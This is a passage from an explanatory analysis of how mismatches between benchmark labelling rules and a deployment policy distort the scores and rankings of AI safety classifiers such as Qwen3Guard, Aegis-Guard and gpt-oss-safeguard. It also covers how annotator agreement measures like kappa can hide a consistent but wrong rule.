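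A larger test set helps against random noise. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, when a fixed labelling budget is large enough, one label each on many items is better for finding the better of two classifiers than a majority vote over several labels each on fewer items. This result requires the labels to be at least as accurate on items that only the better classifier gets right as on items that only the worse one gets right. If they are sufficiently less accurate on the first group, the worse classifier has the higher expected score, and adding more items makes the wrong choice nearly certain.

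The drug benchmark breaks that condition. The follower and the filter disagree only on the harm-reduction questions, where the follower always answers correctly and the label is always wrong. Dorner and Hardt note that collecting several labels per item can make the comparison reliable when their condition fails, but they assume that each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong. Here, more annotators working from the same guidelines would vote for the same wrong label.

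Robustness checks can also miss a policy mismatch. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark that covers several countries, reports 1,000 simulations with labels flipped at random, at rates based on observed disagreement. The model rankings stayed stable, with average rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.98. The paper rightly adds that this does not rule out systematic bias, which includes bias from a policy mismatch.

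### Why the usual corrections fail

If the noise were random and *m* were known, an evaluator could recover true accuracy by solving the last formula for it, which gives (score − *m*) / (1 − 2*m*). On the drug benchmark, this correctly turns the follower's 0.90 into 1.00. But it turns the filter's 1.00 into 1.125, which is impossible for an accuracy. The filter's true accuracy is 0.90.

Less extreme cases are worse in practice because nothing looks wrong. Classifiers A and B from the earlier example scored 0.84 and 0.89, and the correction raises these to about 0.93 and 0.99. A's figure is close to its true accuracy of 0.92, but B's is 14 points too high. The correction applies the same formula to every model, so it cannot correct the ranking, and it widens B's false lead.

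A standard correction for imperfect reference labels fails on the drug benchmark, even though it can allow for mismatches that run in one direction, as they do here. The method, due to Staquet and others, comes from medical statistics. It describes the reference labels by their sensitivity (the share of true positives that the reference marks as positive) and specificity (the share of true negatives that it marks as negative). The drug benchmark's labels have a sensitivity of 100% and, because they mark 100 of the 800 permitted prompts as unsafe, a specificity of 87.5%. With these values, the method gives the drug filter a recall of 150%, which is impossible.

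Staquet's method fails here because it assumes that the classifier's errors on permitted prompts are unrelated to the reference's errors, but the filter makes the same 100 errors as the benchmark. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, tested the method in simulations and found that it worked well when the two sets of errors were independent. When they were correlated, both it and the rival method in the study gave poor estimates unless the correlation was close to zero.

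In the simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference strongly biased the difference between two medical tests only if one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. A model with the annotators' rule built in and a model that follows the target policy differ in the same way. A correction that works for both models needs a separate *a_D* for each, and estimating these values requires a sample of items relabelled under the target policy.

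### What a threshold can repair

Many classifiers produce a risk score, and the operator chooses the cutoff above which an item counts as a violation. Moving the cutoff is sometimes enough to switch from one policy to the other. Suppose a model scores prompts from 0 to 100, with the 200 violations above 80, the harm-reduction questions between 40 and 60, and everything else below 20. A cutoff of 70 then enforces the health service's policy, and a cutoff of 30 reproduces the benchmark's labels.

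This works because both policies put the prompts in the same order of risk and differ only in how much risk they allow. If the model scored harm-reduction questions anywhere from 40 to 100, mixed in with questions about buying and selling, no cutoff would separate the two. Moving the cutoff often fails for scope mismatches too. A model that has never treated fraud as a harm may give a request to forge an invoice a score of 5, and a cutoff low enough to catch it would also flag much of the harmless traffic.

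The theory of label noise makes a similar distinction. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) explains that if the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true class, the best classifiers for the noisy and clean labels differ only in their thresholds. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends part of this result, showing that the order of scores can also survive some kinds of noise that depend on the item. There is no reason to expect a harm-reduction exception to meet those conditions, since it selects prompts by their purpose, and some of them will look as dangerous as real violations.

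*FlexGuard* (2026) gives some evidence from real moderation models. The paper introduces a model that outputs a risk score from 0 to 100 so that operators can set their own strictness. It also reports that existing moderators' performance dropped substantially when they were tested at different levels of strictness, even with a threshold tuned for each level.

Tuning on the wrong labels can also do harm, because optimising the benchmark score makes the model follow the annotators' policy more closely. If the health service starts with a cutoff of 70, its model has a benchmark accuracy of 0.90. Lowering the cutoff to 30 raises accuracy to 1.00, but the service then blocks all 100 harm-reduction questions.

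### Exact-match scoring over several policies

Some tests give a classifier several policies at once and count an item as correct only if the verdict matches the reference label under every policy. Small label error rates then compound quickly. If each reference label is right with probability *r*, independently of the others, all *k* labels for an item are right with probability *r* to the power of *k*. For ten policies and labels that are right 95% of the time, this is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 0.60, so a model that applied all ten policies perfectly would appear to fail on about two items in five.

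A rate of 95% is realistic for a careful benchmark. In an audit of *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which tests image classifiers under changing policies, people judged 95% of the labels reasonable under the stated policy. If 99% of the labels were right, the ceiling for ten policies would be 0.90.

The ceiling depends on bad labels being independent of each other. A perfect model could still score 0.95 if all the bad labels fell on the same 5% of items, but it would score 0.50 if no item had more than one. A policy mismatch probably makes bad labels cluster, since a prompt that annotators misjudge under a drug policy may well be misjudged under a policy on medical advice too.

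The classifier's own mistakes compound in the same way. A model that is right 95% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would score about 0.60 against perfect labels and about 0.37 against labels that are also 95% right.

In OpenAI's internal test of gpt-oss-safeguard, exact-match scores ranged from 32.1% for the smaller of the two general models it was built from to 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, a policy-reading classifier that OpenAI uses internally. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%. The same models reach F1 scores of around 80% on public datasets, but exact match is a much harsher measure because a model must be right on every policy at once. If the test had ten policies and flawless labels, 52.2% would mean that Safety Reasoner was right about 94% of the time on each policy. OpenAI does not give the number of policies or the error rate of its reference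 labels, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the shortfall comes from the models.

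## Published scores that depend on which policy the labels follow

Tests of real classifiers show the same effects as the drug benchmark, and in at least one case the effect determines which model ranks first. The clearest evidence comes from classifiers that offer two settings for borderline content. When the stricter setting scores higher than the looser one on one benchmark and lower on another, the two benchmarks probably label borderline content by different standards.

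### Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes

Qwen3Guard is a family of safety classifiers from Qwen (2025), Alibaba's language-model team. It uses a fixed list of harm categories and labels content as safe, unsafe or controversial. Content is controversial if its harmfulness depends on the context or on which application is using the classifier. Strict mode counts controversial content as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe.

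Few of the 1.19 million training examples had the controversial label at first, so Qwen used other classifiers to find more. An early experiment had shown that the ratio of safe to unsafe training examples changes how readily a classifier flags borderline items. Qwen split its data into halves and used different ratios to train a strict and a loose classifier on the first half. Both then labelled the second half, and any item on which they disagreed became controversial. Qwen swapped the halves and repeated the process, then used a larger model to clean up the labels. (The report contradicts itself on which ratio makes a classifier strict. One passage says that extra safe examples make it more permissive, and a later one says that the strict classifier had the extra safe examples.)

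This procedure finds the items closest to the classifiers' own boundary, on the assumption that policies tend to differ there. It doesn't compare any written policies. The two modes therefore work like two cutoffs on one risk score. They can help when policies set different thresholds, but a model that has never classified a subject as harmful is unlikely to label it controversial.

The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for the largest version (8 billion parameters) on seven English prompt sets. PolyGuard-Qwen-7B is the strongest competing model in Qwen's comparison. SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench consist mainly of plainly harmful requests.

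| Test set | Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | PolyGuard-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| Aegis 1.0 | 91.4 | 76.0 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 |

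Switching from strict to loose mode raises F1 by about 14 points on ToxicChat and 12 on OpenAI's set, but lowers it by 15 on Aegis 1.0. Qwen attributes the difference between Aegis and OpenAI's set to stricter labelling rules in Aegis. WildGuard's results support this explanation, since the model fits the Aegis labels well but flags too much on OpenAI's set. The explanation is less certain for ToxicChat, where only about 7% of prompts are toxic. False alarms lower F1 more when violations are rare, so loose mode might have scored higher there even if the annotators had used the same threshold as in Aegis.

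The difference is even larger on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts. Across the 30 languages that Qwen groups as "others", the 8B model averages 83.9 in strict mode and 43.9 in loose mode.

Qwen3Guard's headline average of 90.0 on the seven English prompt sets uses the better mode for each set. That is loose mode for ToxicChat and OpenAI's set, and strict mode for the other five. With one mode throughout, the average is 86.2 or 86.3, slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0, so Qwen3Guard's first place on English prompts depends on changing the mode to suit each set's labels.

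In Qwen's defence, the report discloses the choice and gives both scores, so anyone can redo the calculation. An operator would also pick a mode. If their policy were about as permissive as OpenAI's 2022 rules, they would run the model in loose mode, and 81.3 would be more useful to them than any average.

That defence is only partly fair, because an operator picks a mode from the policy or a small labelled sample, while Qwen picked the one that agreed better with the test labels. On the three sets with big swings this probably made no difference, because even a modest sample would have led to the same choice. The larger problem is that the rivals were scored without any such choice. Many classifiers can produce a probability along with the verdict, so a tester could also tune a cutoff for each of them on each set. Until someone does, the gap between 90.0 and 87.0 is weak evidence about which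 model is better.

Qwen also trained a 4B version without the controversial label. The last column below averages its results over the same seven sets of prompts.

| Qwen3Guard-4B, before the label clean-up | ToxicChat | OpenAI set | Aegis 1.0 | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the controversial label | 71.1 | 70.2 | 86.1 | 85.8 |
| With the label, strict mode | 66.2 | 67.9 | 90.9 | 85.6 |
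| With the label, loose mode | 80.9 | 80.2 | 75.3 | 85.1 |
| With the label, better mode for each set | 80.9 | 80.2 | 90.9 | 89.4 |

When kept in one mode for every set, the model with the extra label does no better on average than the model without it. The whole 3.6-point gain comes from choosing the mode for each set. On all three sets shown, the two-verdict model scores between the strict and loose modes, as a model with a single cutoff somewhere in the middle would.

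The mode matters much less for chatbot responses than for prompts. On responses, Qwen3Guard's 8B model averages 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode, both ahead of the best rival, WildGuard, at 79.9. Qwen plausibly hypothesizes that prompts are more contentious because some benchmark builders let a borderline prompt through, expecting the chatbot to answer it safely, while others want to stop it before it reaches the chatbot.

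### Aegis-Guard's two versions

The defensive and permissive models that Ghosh and colleagues trained in 2024 are an earlier example of this. Both are versions of Llama Guard fine-tuned on the same Aegis examples, and they differ only in how the ambiguous Needs Caution items were counted in training.

Ghosh and colleagues report F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for each model. F1 depends on the cutoff. AUPRC summarises precision and recall over every possible cutoff, so it depends only on how the model ranks the items.

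| Test set | Defensive, F1 | Permissive, F1 | Defensive, AUPRC | Permissive, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| OpenAI moderation set | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.844 | 0.847 |
| ToxicChat | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.699 | 0.703 |

The two versions rank items about equally well on every set, but the defensive version scores nine F1 points higher on Aegis and nine points lower on OpenAI's set. Nearly all of that difference must come from where each version sets the cutoff between safe and unsafe.

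OpenAI's moderation service is a more extreme case in the same table, with an AUPRC of 0.895 on Aegis but an F1 of only 0.34. A random ranking would have an AUPRC about equal to the unsafe share of the test set, which is more than half. Even so, the service ranks the items far better than its F1 suggests. It seems to pass most of what the Aegis annotators called unsafe because its cutoff suits a different policy.

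Rao and colleagues later ran both versions of Aegis-Guard on five public sets of prompts. The defensive version scored higher on Aegis, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, and the permissive version scored higher on ToxicChat and OpenAI's set. Both averaged 80.0. Using the better version's score for each set, as Qwen did with its modes, would have raised the average to 82.0.

Two models with the same average F1 can behave very differently in use, so the average doesn't help an operator choose between them. Rao and colleagues placed the defensive and permissive versions in front of a chatbot, Tulu 2, and sent each setup 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. With the defensive version, 12.4% of the harmful prompts succeeded and the system refused 16.0% of the harmless ones. With the permissive version, the figures were 32.7% and 3.6%.

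### Tests built on one company's rules

Strict and loose modes change the threshold, but scope mismatches can have larger effects, as results from the game platform Roblox suggest. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier called Roblox Guard and a test set of 2,872 chatbot exchanges. Policy experts labelled the responses under Roblox's rules, which cover subjects that most safety taxonomies leave out, such as directing users to other platforms, asking for donations and discussing political figures.

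| Model | F1 on Roblox's test set | F1 on OpenAI's moderation set |
|---|---|---|
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 79.6 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4o | 66.3 | 70.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 55.5 | 82.1 |
| WildGuard | 15.1 | 72.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.5 | 79.4 |

Llama Guard 3 scores nine points higher than Roblox Guard on OpenAI's labels but 76 points lower on Roblox's. About 31% of the Roblox set violates the rules, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 47, far above the scores of WildGuard and Llama Guard 3.

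Differences in scope probably explain only part of Llama Guard 3's low score. An F1 of 3.5 means it caught roughly 16 of the 892 violations, if it raised few false alarms. But the set includes 90 violations concerning terrorism and violent extremism and 124 concerning illegal or regulated goods, subjects that Llama Guard's own categories at least partly cover. Either Roblox also has a much lower threshold for what counts as a violation, or something went wrong in the test. Nandwana and colleagues also don't make clear whether the rival models received Roblox's taxonomy or kept their own. The low scores reflect the difference between the policies if the models kept their own, or a failure to follow Roblox's rules if those were in the prompt.

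Most of Roblox Guard's advantage on the Roblox set seems to come from having learned the policy behind the labels. Nandwana and colleagues generated much of its training data from a document listing Roblox's categories, and used language models to judge the results against Roblox's community standards. When they trained the model on public datasets alone, its F1 on the Roblox set fell from 79.6 to 20.3. They present the higher score as evidence that the model adapts to new taxonomies without tuning for the task, but the drop is evidence against this.

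One of the three prompt sets behind Qwen's Chinese results is an in-house collection on politically sensitive topics, a category in Qwen's own policy. Qwen3Guard's 8B model scores 88.6 on this set in strict mode. No rival scores above 48.3, although flagging all 1,412 prompts would score 75.8. Across the three sets, Qwen3Guard's reported average is 85.1, compared with 68.4 for PolyGuard. Without the in-house set, Qwen3Guard's lead shrinks from about 17 points to 5. If Qwen3Guard is also kept in strict mode on the other two sets, PolyGuard leads by half a point.

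### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-safeguard

All the classifiers discussed so far, except GPT-4o and perhaps Roblox Guard, have a policy built in by training. A policy-conditioned classifier lets its operator supply the policy, but this avoids the problem only if the operator knows which policy the labels follow. For a public benchmark, the full rule behind the labels is usually unavailable.

OpenAI was better placed than most to test gpt-oss-safeguard on its 2022 moderation set, because it had written the annotators' instructions. It used its current internal policies as the prompt and adapted one of them to account for changes since 2022. For ToxicChat, it used a short hand-written prompt based on some of its internal policies. It published neither the policies nor the prompt, so outsiders cannot check how closely they match the labels.

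| Model | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 | Internal test, all policies correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 82.9 | 79.3 | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 82.9 | 79.9 | 43.6% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 82.8 | 81.3 | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 79.8 | 81.0 | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.4 | 76.7 | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7 | 75.9 | 32.1% |

The last column is the internal exact-match test. Training the 20B model to follow policies raised its score on that test by 11.5 points, but by only about 4 points on each public set. The gains differ partly because exact-match scoring magnifies differences between models. Public labels that conflict with the policy in the prompt may also contribute.

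The ranking of the models also depends on the test. GPT-5-thinking scores higher than both gpt-oss-safeguard models on ToxicChat and lower than both on the other two tests. The differences are small, and OpenAI reports no statistically significant advantage for gpt-oss-safeguard over Safety Reasoner on the 2022 set.

A model can score high on these public sets without reading a policy. In Qwen's comparison, the 9B version of ShieldGemma scores 82.1 on OpenAI's set, less than a point below gpt-oss-safeguard. On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard-8B in loose mode scores 82.8, above every model in OpenAI's table. Comparisons across reports are rough because the samples may differ, but given these scores, an operator has little reason to treat a score of about 80 on either set as evidence that a model will follow a new policy.

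### The same model at 0.32 and 0.90

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower score for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on ToxicChat than OpenAI does. The paper presents a system in which language models argue over whether a chatbot's response breaks a policy, quoting clauses from the policy. It uses gpt-oss-safeguard-20b as a baseline and gives it a score of 0.32, compared with OpenAI's 0.80 on the same decimal scale.

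| Test of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Policy in the prompt | Rule behind the labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 moderation set | OpenAI's current policies, one adapted | OpenAI's 2022 policy | 0.83 |
| OpenAI, ToxicChat | Short prompt based on OpenAI's policies | ToxicChat's annotators | 0.80 |
| Suleymanov and colleagues, 270 ToxicChat items | Condensed MLCommons policy | ToxicChat's annotators | 0.32 |
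| Suleymanov and colleagues, human-labelled responses | Condensed MLCommons policy | MLCommons policy | 0.90 |

In the last two rows, the same model with the same prompt scores 0.32 on labels from another policy and 0.90 on labels from its own. The gap is not a direct measurement of policy mismatch, because the items also differ and the ToxicChat test has other problems.

The most obvious difference is which message is judged. In the prompt printed in their appendix, Suleymanov and colleagues tell the model to judge the chatbot's response and to use the user's message only for context, but ToxicChat's labels apply to the user's message. Whenever a user wrote something toxic and the chatbot replied harmlessly, a model that followed its instructions would output "safe" and be marked wrong. This would produce many false negatives, which is consistent with the model's recall of only 0.24.

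Other classifiers' scores suggest that something besides the MLCommons policy is involved. WildGuard's F1 is 0.53 on the 270 items and about 0.71 in Qwen's test on ToxicChat. ShieldGemma-9B's scores are 0.24 and 0.69. Neither received the long MLCommons prompt, but Suleymanov and colleagues used both to judge responses. No system in their comparison scores above 0.58.

The published accuracy, recall and F1 are consistent with each other only if about 90 of the 270 items count as violations. That is hard to reconcile with the appendix, which describes 180 instances of toxicity and 90 of jailbreaking, with some overlap in other labels. If only the jailbreak prompts counted as violations, the test would measure something much narrower than OpenAI's test does. With 90 violations, flagging every item would give an F1 of 0.50. The high proportion of violations should make a high F1 easier to reach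 than on ToxicChat as a whole, so it can't explain the low score.

A comparison within *CourtGuard* gives better evidence that the choice of policy matters. When the debating system used gpt-oss-20b and, apparently, only the MLCommons policy, it had a recall of 0.26 on the ToxicChat items, close to gpt-oss-safeguard's 0.24. With OpenAI's usage policies added and the same two rounds of debate, recall rose to 0.59. With Llama-3-70B instead, it rose from 0.13 to 0.47. The items and labels stayed the same, so a large share of the misses under the MLCommons policy alone were probably items it didn't clearly prohibit. Suleymanov and colleagues also argue that some of ToxicChat's labels are simply wrong, which would lower every system's score.

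Together these results make policy and unit mismatches the most likely causes of the gap between 0.80 and 0.32, but they don't show how much each contributes. To find out, someone could run gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on the same 270 items with OpenAI's short prompt, and then with the MLCommons policy applied to the user's message instead of the response.

The 0.90 comes from a test in which the labels and the model's instructions matched more closely. Three people labelled 850 chatbot responses under the MLCommons policy, with a kappa of 0.786, and the majority label became the ground truth. The model's prompt contained a condensed version of that policy, and the model judged the same unit as the annotators. Its precision and recall were both about 0.90. Suleymanov and colleagues say they expected it to do well because its prompt and the labels follow the same standard.

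That explanation is reasonable, but the other scores on these responses complicate it. WildGuard, which was never given the MLCommons policy, has an F1 of 0.87. Llama Guard 3 has only 0.60, although its categories come from MLCommons. A shared policy was therefore neither necessary for a good score nor enough to guarantee one. Perhaps most of the responses were clear enough to get the same label under any sensible policy.

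The detailed results also contain a mistake, since two of the nine groups of responses have identical scores for every model. This looks like a copying error in the breakdown, because the nine groups as printed add up to 776 correct verdicts for gpt-oss-safeguard, while its overall counts include 781. The mistake probably doesn't affect the 0.90.

A difference between the policy and the annotators' instructions does not always lower scores by much. Suleymanov and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on 100 Wikipedia edits, half of them labeled as vandalism in a 2010 corpus, using Wikipedia's vandalism policy as it stood in 2024. The model classified 90 edits correctly, and the general model it was built from classified 86 correctly.

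## Why annotators disagree and what their labels reveal

Dataset papers usually report how often annotators agreed as evidence that the labels are reliable. High agreement suggests that the annotators followed the same rule, but that rule may not be the policy the classifier is told to enforce. Disagreement can be more informative because it sometimes shows which rules individual annotators had in mind.

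### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. It can be high by chance alone when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula as

κ = (*P_o* − *P_e*) / (1 − *P_e*)

where *P_o* is the observed agreement and *P_e* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label.

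Suppose annotators A and B label the same 100 prompts.

| | B: unsafe | B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| A: unsafe | 15 | 5 |
| A: safe | 5 | 75 |

They agree on 90 prompts, so *P_o* is 0.90. Each marks 20% as unsafe, so by chance they would both say "unsafe" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of prompts and both say "safe" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. *P_e* is therefore 0.68, and kappa is 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats a common convention that a kappa above 0.6 is acceptable and one above 0.8 is strong. These cutoffs are hard to apply across datasets because kappa depends on how common each label is. If A and B had both marked one prompt as unsafe, each marked five more as unsafe that the other marked as safe, and agreed that the remaining 89 were safe, they would still agree on 90% of prompts, but kappa would be 0.11.

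If one annotator marks every item as safe, *P_o* and *P_e* both equal the share that the other annotator marked as safe, so kappa is zero however often the two agree. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media commentary to track AI harms, reports a kappa of 0.000 because one annotator gave every item the dominant label. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 on a rating scale where the raters gave identical scores 78.6% of the time.

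Some researchers therefore add Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable when labels are lopsided. But AC1 can overstate agreement. Two people who each mark a random 7% of prompts as unsafe without reading them, as in the earlier ToxicChat example, would agree on 87% of prompts and have an AC1 of about 0.85, but a kappa of zero. Looking at raw agreement, kappa and the share of each label together is safest.

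Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. For each item, it takes the share of annotator pairs who agree, so if two of three annotators say "unsafe", one pair in three agrees. *P_o* is the average of this share over all items, and *P_e* is the sum of the squares of the overall label shares.

### Agreement on the wrong rule

Kappa measures how much annotators agree with each other, so it can't show whether their labels follow the target policy. In the drug benchmark, two annotators who both mark all 300 drug prompts as unsafe have a kappa of 1.00, even though 100 of their labels are wrong under the health service's policy.

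Kappa is lower when the annotators' labels are compared with the correct ones, but perhaps not low enough to worry anyone. Their labels match the policy on 900 of the 1,000 prompts. Chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62, so kappa is about 0.74. That is comfortably above the usual cutoff, even though the annotators got every harm-reduction question wrong.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They point out that annotators can agree while misreading a concept in the same way or sharing a bad assumption. In the terms they borrow from measurement theory, agreement is evidence of reliability (whether a measurement can be repeated) but not of validity (whether it is correct).

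A team can also raise agreement through its choice of annotators. The BeaverTails team hired people whose test answers matched its own, so the hiring explains part of the agreement it measured later.

### What detailed guidelines change

Röttger and colleagues measured how much of annotators' agreement comes from their instructions. They randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and each group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group gave their personal opinions. The other two judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. One of these groups had only a short definition, and the other also had detailed guidelines.

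| Group | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | None; personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Control | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Prescriptive | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Solving the kappa formula for *P_e* gives a chance agreement of about 67% for the descriptive group, 68% for the control group and 71% for the prescriptive group. The first two groups therefore agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

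The control group's results matter most for anyone using a public benchmark. Its annotators were given a short definition of hate speech, but they agreed no more than annotators given no definition, and the posts they disagreed on did not differ systematically from those that divided the descriptive group. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little instruction tend to fall back on their own views. If that holds for other harms, the labels in a dataset with a one-line definition mostly reflect the annotators' opinions rather than the definition.

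The experiment covers only one kind of harm and 200 posts. It also measures consistency rather than correctness, so a fourth group with equally detailed but different guidelines might have agreed just as well on different labels. No guidelines cover every case. Röttger and colleagues note that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, and that Facebook's content guidelines for moderators, shared by a whistleblower in 2021, ran to 300 pages.

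A detailed rubric doesn't guarantee agreement, either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health prompts. They first spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences, then scored eight aspects of each response from 1 to 5, using a rubric that described every point on the scale. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight aspects. Anything below 0.40 conventionally counts as poor agreement.

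The lowest figure was for how clearly a response set out the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this aspect, and explained in an interview that a high score required the chatbot to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2 in 163 cases out of 170. (A rater who hardly varies also pushes the correlation down, much as with kappa, but the gap between the two standards is real.)

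The rubric evidently described good and bad responses without saying whether an explicit reminder was necessary, which one more sentence would have settled. Jafari and colleagues see the disagreement as a conflict of values that better measurement can't resolve. They are probably right that no rubric would change the psychiatrists' minds, but an operator could still choose one of the two standards and ask all three psychiatrists to apply it.

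### Three sources of disagreement

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides disagreement into mistakes about the task, ambiguous wording in the policy, and differences in values. All three produce the same conflicting labels but need different remedies.

A common mistake among annotators is to judge the wrong thing. For *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people to rate how harmful AI-generated images were, and collected 5,372 comments on 1,000 pairs of prompts and images. The researchers told annotators to prioritise the image, but many of the comments were about the prompt. One annotator said that the image wasn't harmful "but the prompt definitely is". Some also treated distorted faces as signs of harm, although the instructions did not mention image quality. A third of the annotators left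 no comments, so it is hard to say how common these mistakes were. Benchmark designers can address this by stating clearly what the label applies to, training annotators on it and checking their early work.

When a policy's wording is ambiguous, careful annotators can reasonably interpret it in different ways. In an example from Oesterling and colleagues, a ban on "offensive language" does not say whether quoting such language for educational purposes is a violation. Giving annotators more training won't help if the trainers don't know the answer, so the policy's writers have to decide and write it down.

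Sometimes the item is unclear rather than the policy, as when a moderator can't tell whether a threat is a joke between friends. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a tool in which each annotator gives a range of possible answers. A wide range from one person suggests the item is ambiguous and needs more context, while ranges that don't overlap suggest people disagree about the answer.

Some annotators disagree because their values differ. They understand both the item and the policy's wording but still want different outcomes. More training would only teach them to reproduce the trainer's preference. Someone has to choose which outcome the policy should require, preferably after hearing from the people it affects. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of disagreement overlaps with disagreement over ambiguous wording, because clarifying a vague policy often means favoring one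 set of values.

Annotators probably disagree about toxic language more because their judgments are subjective than because they make mistakes. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Sandri and others that found subjectivity to be the main source of disagreement about offensive language, ahead of sloppy work, ambiguity and missing information. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) reach a similar conclusion from Reddit comments in six languages, where apparent disagreements often turned out to be defensible readings of the same comment. If so, correcting label errors in a toxicity dataset would leave much of the disagreement in place.

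### What a majority vote removes

Most datasets use the majority label from a handful of annotators. This works well when disagreements are random slips, but badly when they come from differing values. Suppose 40% of potential annotators think a certain kind of joke is unsafe. A panel of three drawn at random will label it unsafe about 35% of the time. Two such panels will give it different labels about 46% of the time, so the released label depends mostly on who happened to be on the panel.

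A much larger panel would almost always call the joke safe. That is more stable, but the 40% have disappeared from the data.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset from Google researchers. Its smaller part contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. All 123 raters, who were from the United States and varied in age, gender and ethnicity, answered 16 safety questions about the last reply in every conversation. Aroyo and colleagues counted a rater's verdict as unsafe if any answer was "yes". They excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, leaving 104. About 60% of the remaining verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

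Google's trust and safety experts, who write rater guidelines and oversee evaluations, also labelled the conversations. One expert labelled each conversation, and a pool of five checked the result. These labels differ from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened on only 4%.

If an operator's target policy were the rule those experts applied, the crowd's labels would have a mismatch rate of 0.34. A classifier that followed the policy perfectly would be 66% accurate on them, and most of its apparent errors would be false alarms. One possible reason for this imbalance is that many harms are obvious only to some people. If 40 of the 104 raters recognise a coded insult and the rest see nothing wrong, the majority label is "safe".

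Researchers who want to keep disagreement in the data argue that it contains information about both the items and the annotators. Markov and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Waseem in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about hate speech. Averaging the two groups' labels would hide that difference. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) found that even examples with low agreement are useful for training a model to detect offensive language, so discarding them or settling them by coin toss wastes data.

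A moderation system has to make one decision about each post, even when annotators split 60–40. The split shows what the annotators thought, which helps in deciding what the policy should be, but it doesn't show what an existing policy requires. The health service's policy allows the fentanyl question even if 40% of annotators would remove it.

Röttger and colleagues think each approach suits its own purpose, but they object to datasets that fall between the two, with too little guidance for consistent labels and too few annotators to represent the range of opinion. Representing that range would take dozens or hundreds of annotators for each item. One study they cite used 641 annotators but could cover only 15 texts. Many safety labels are the majority vote of three crowd workers following a vague guideline. By that standard, such a vote neither represents the range of opinion nor applies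 a rule consistently.

The reply seems right for testing a policy-conditioned classifier. Disagreement is still worth recording, because it points to a mistake or a gap in the wording when annotators follow a written rule.

### Learning an annotator's rule from the labels

It is difficult to tell from labels alone why annotators disagree. Asking annotators to explain each label is expensive, and people often can't say accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead fit a small, readable model to the past labels of each annotator, whether a person or an LLM. They call this an Annotator Policy Model, and it is meant to describe the annotator's unstated policy.

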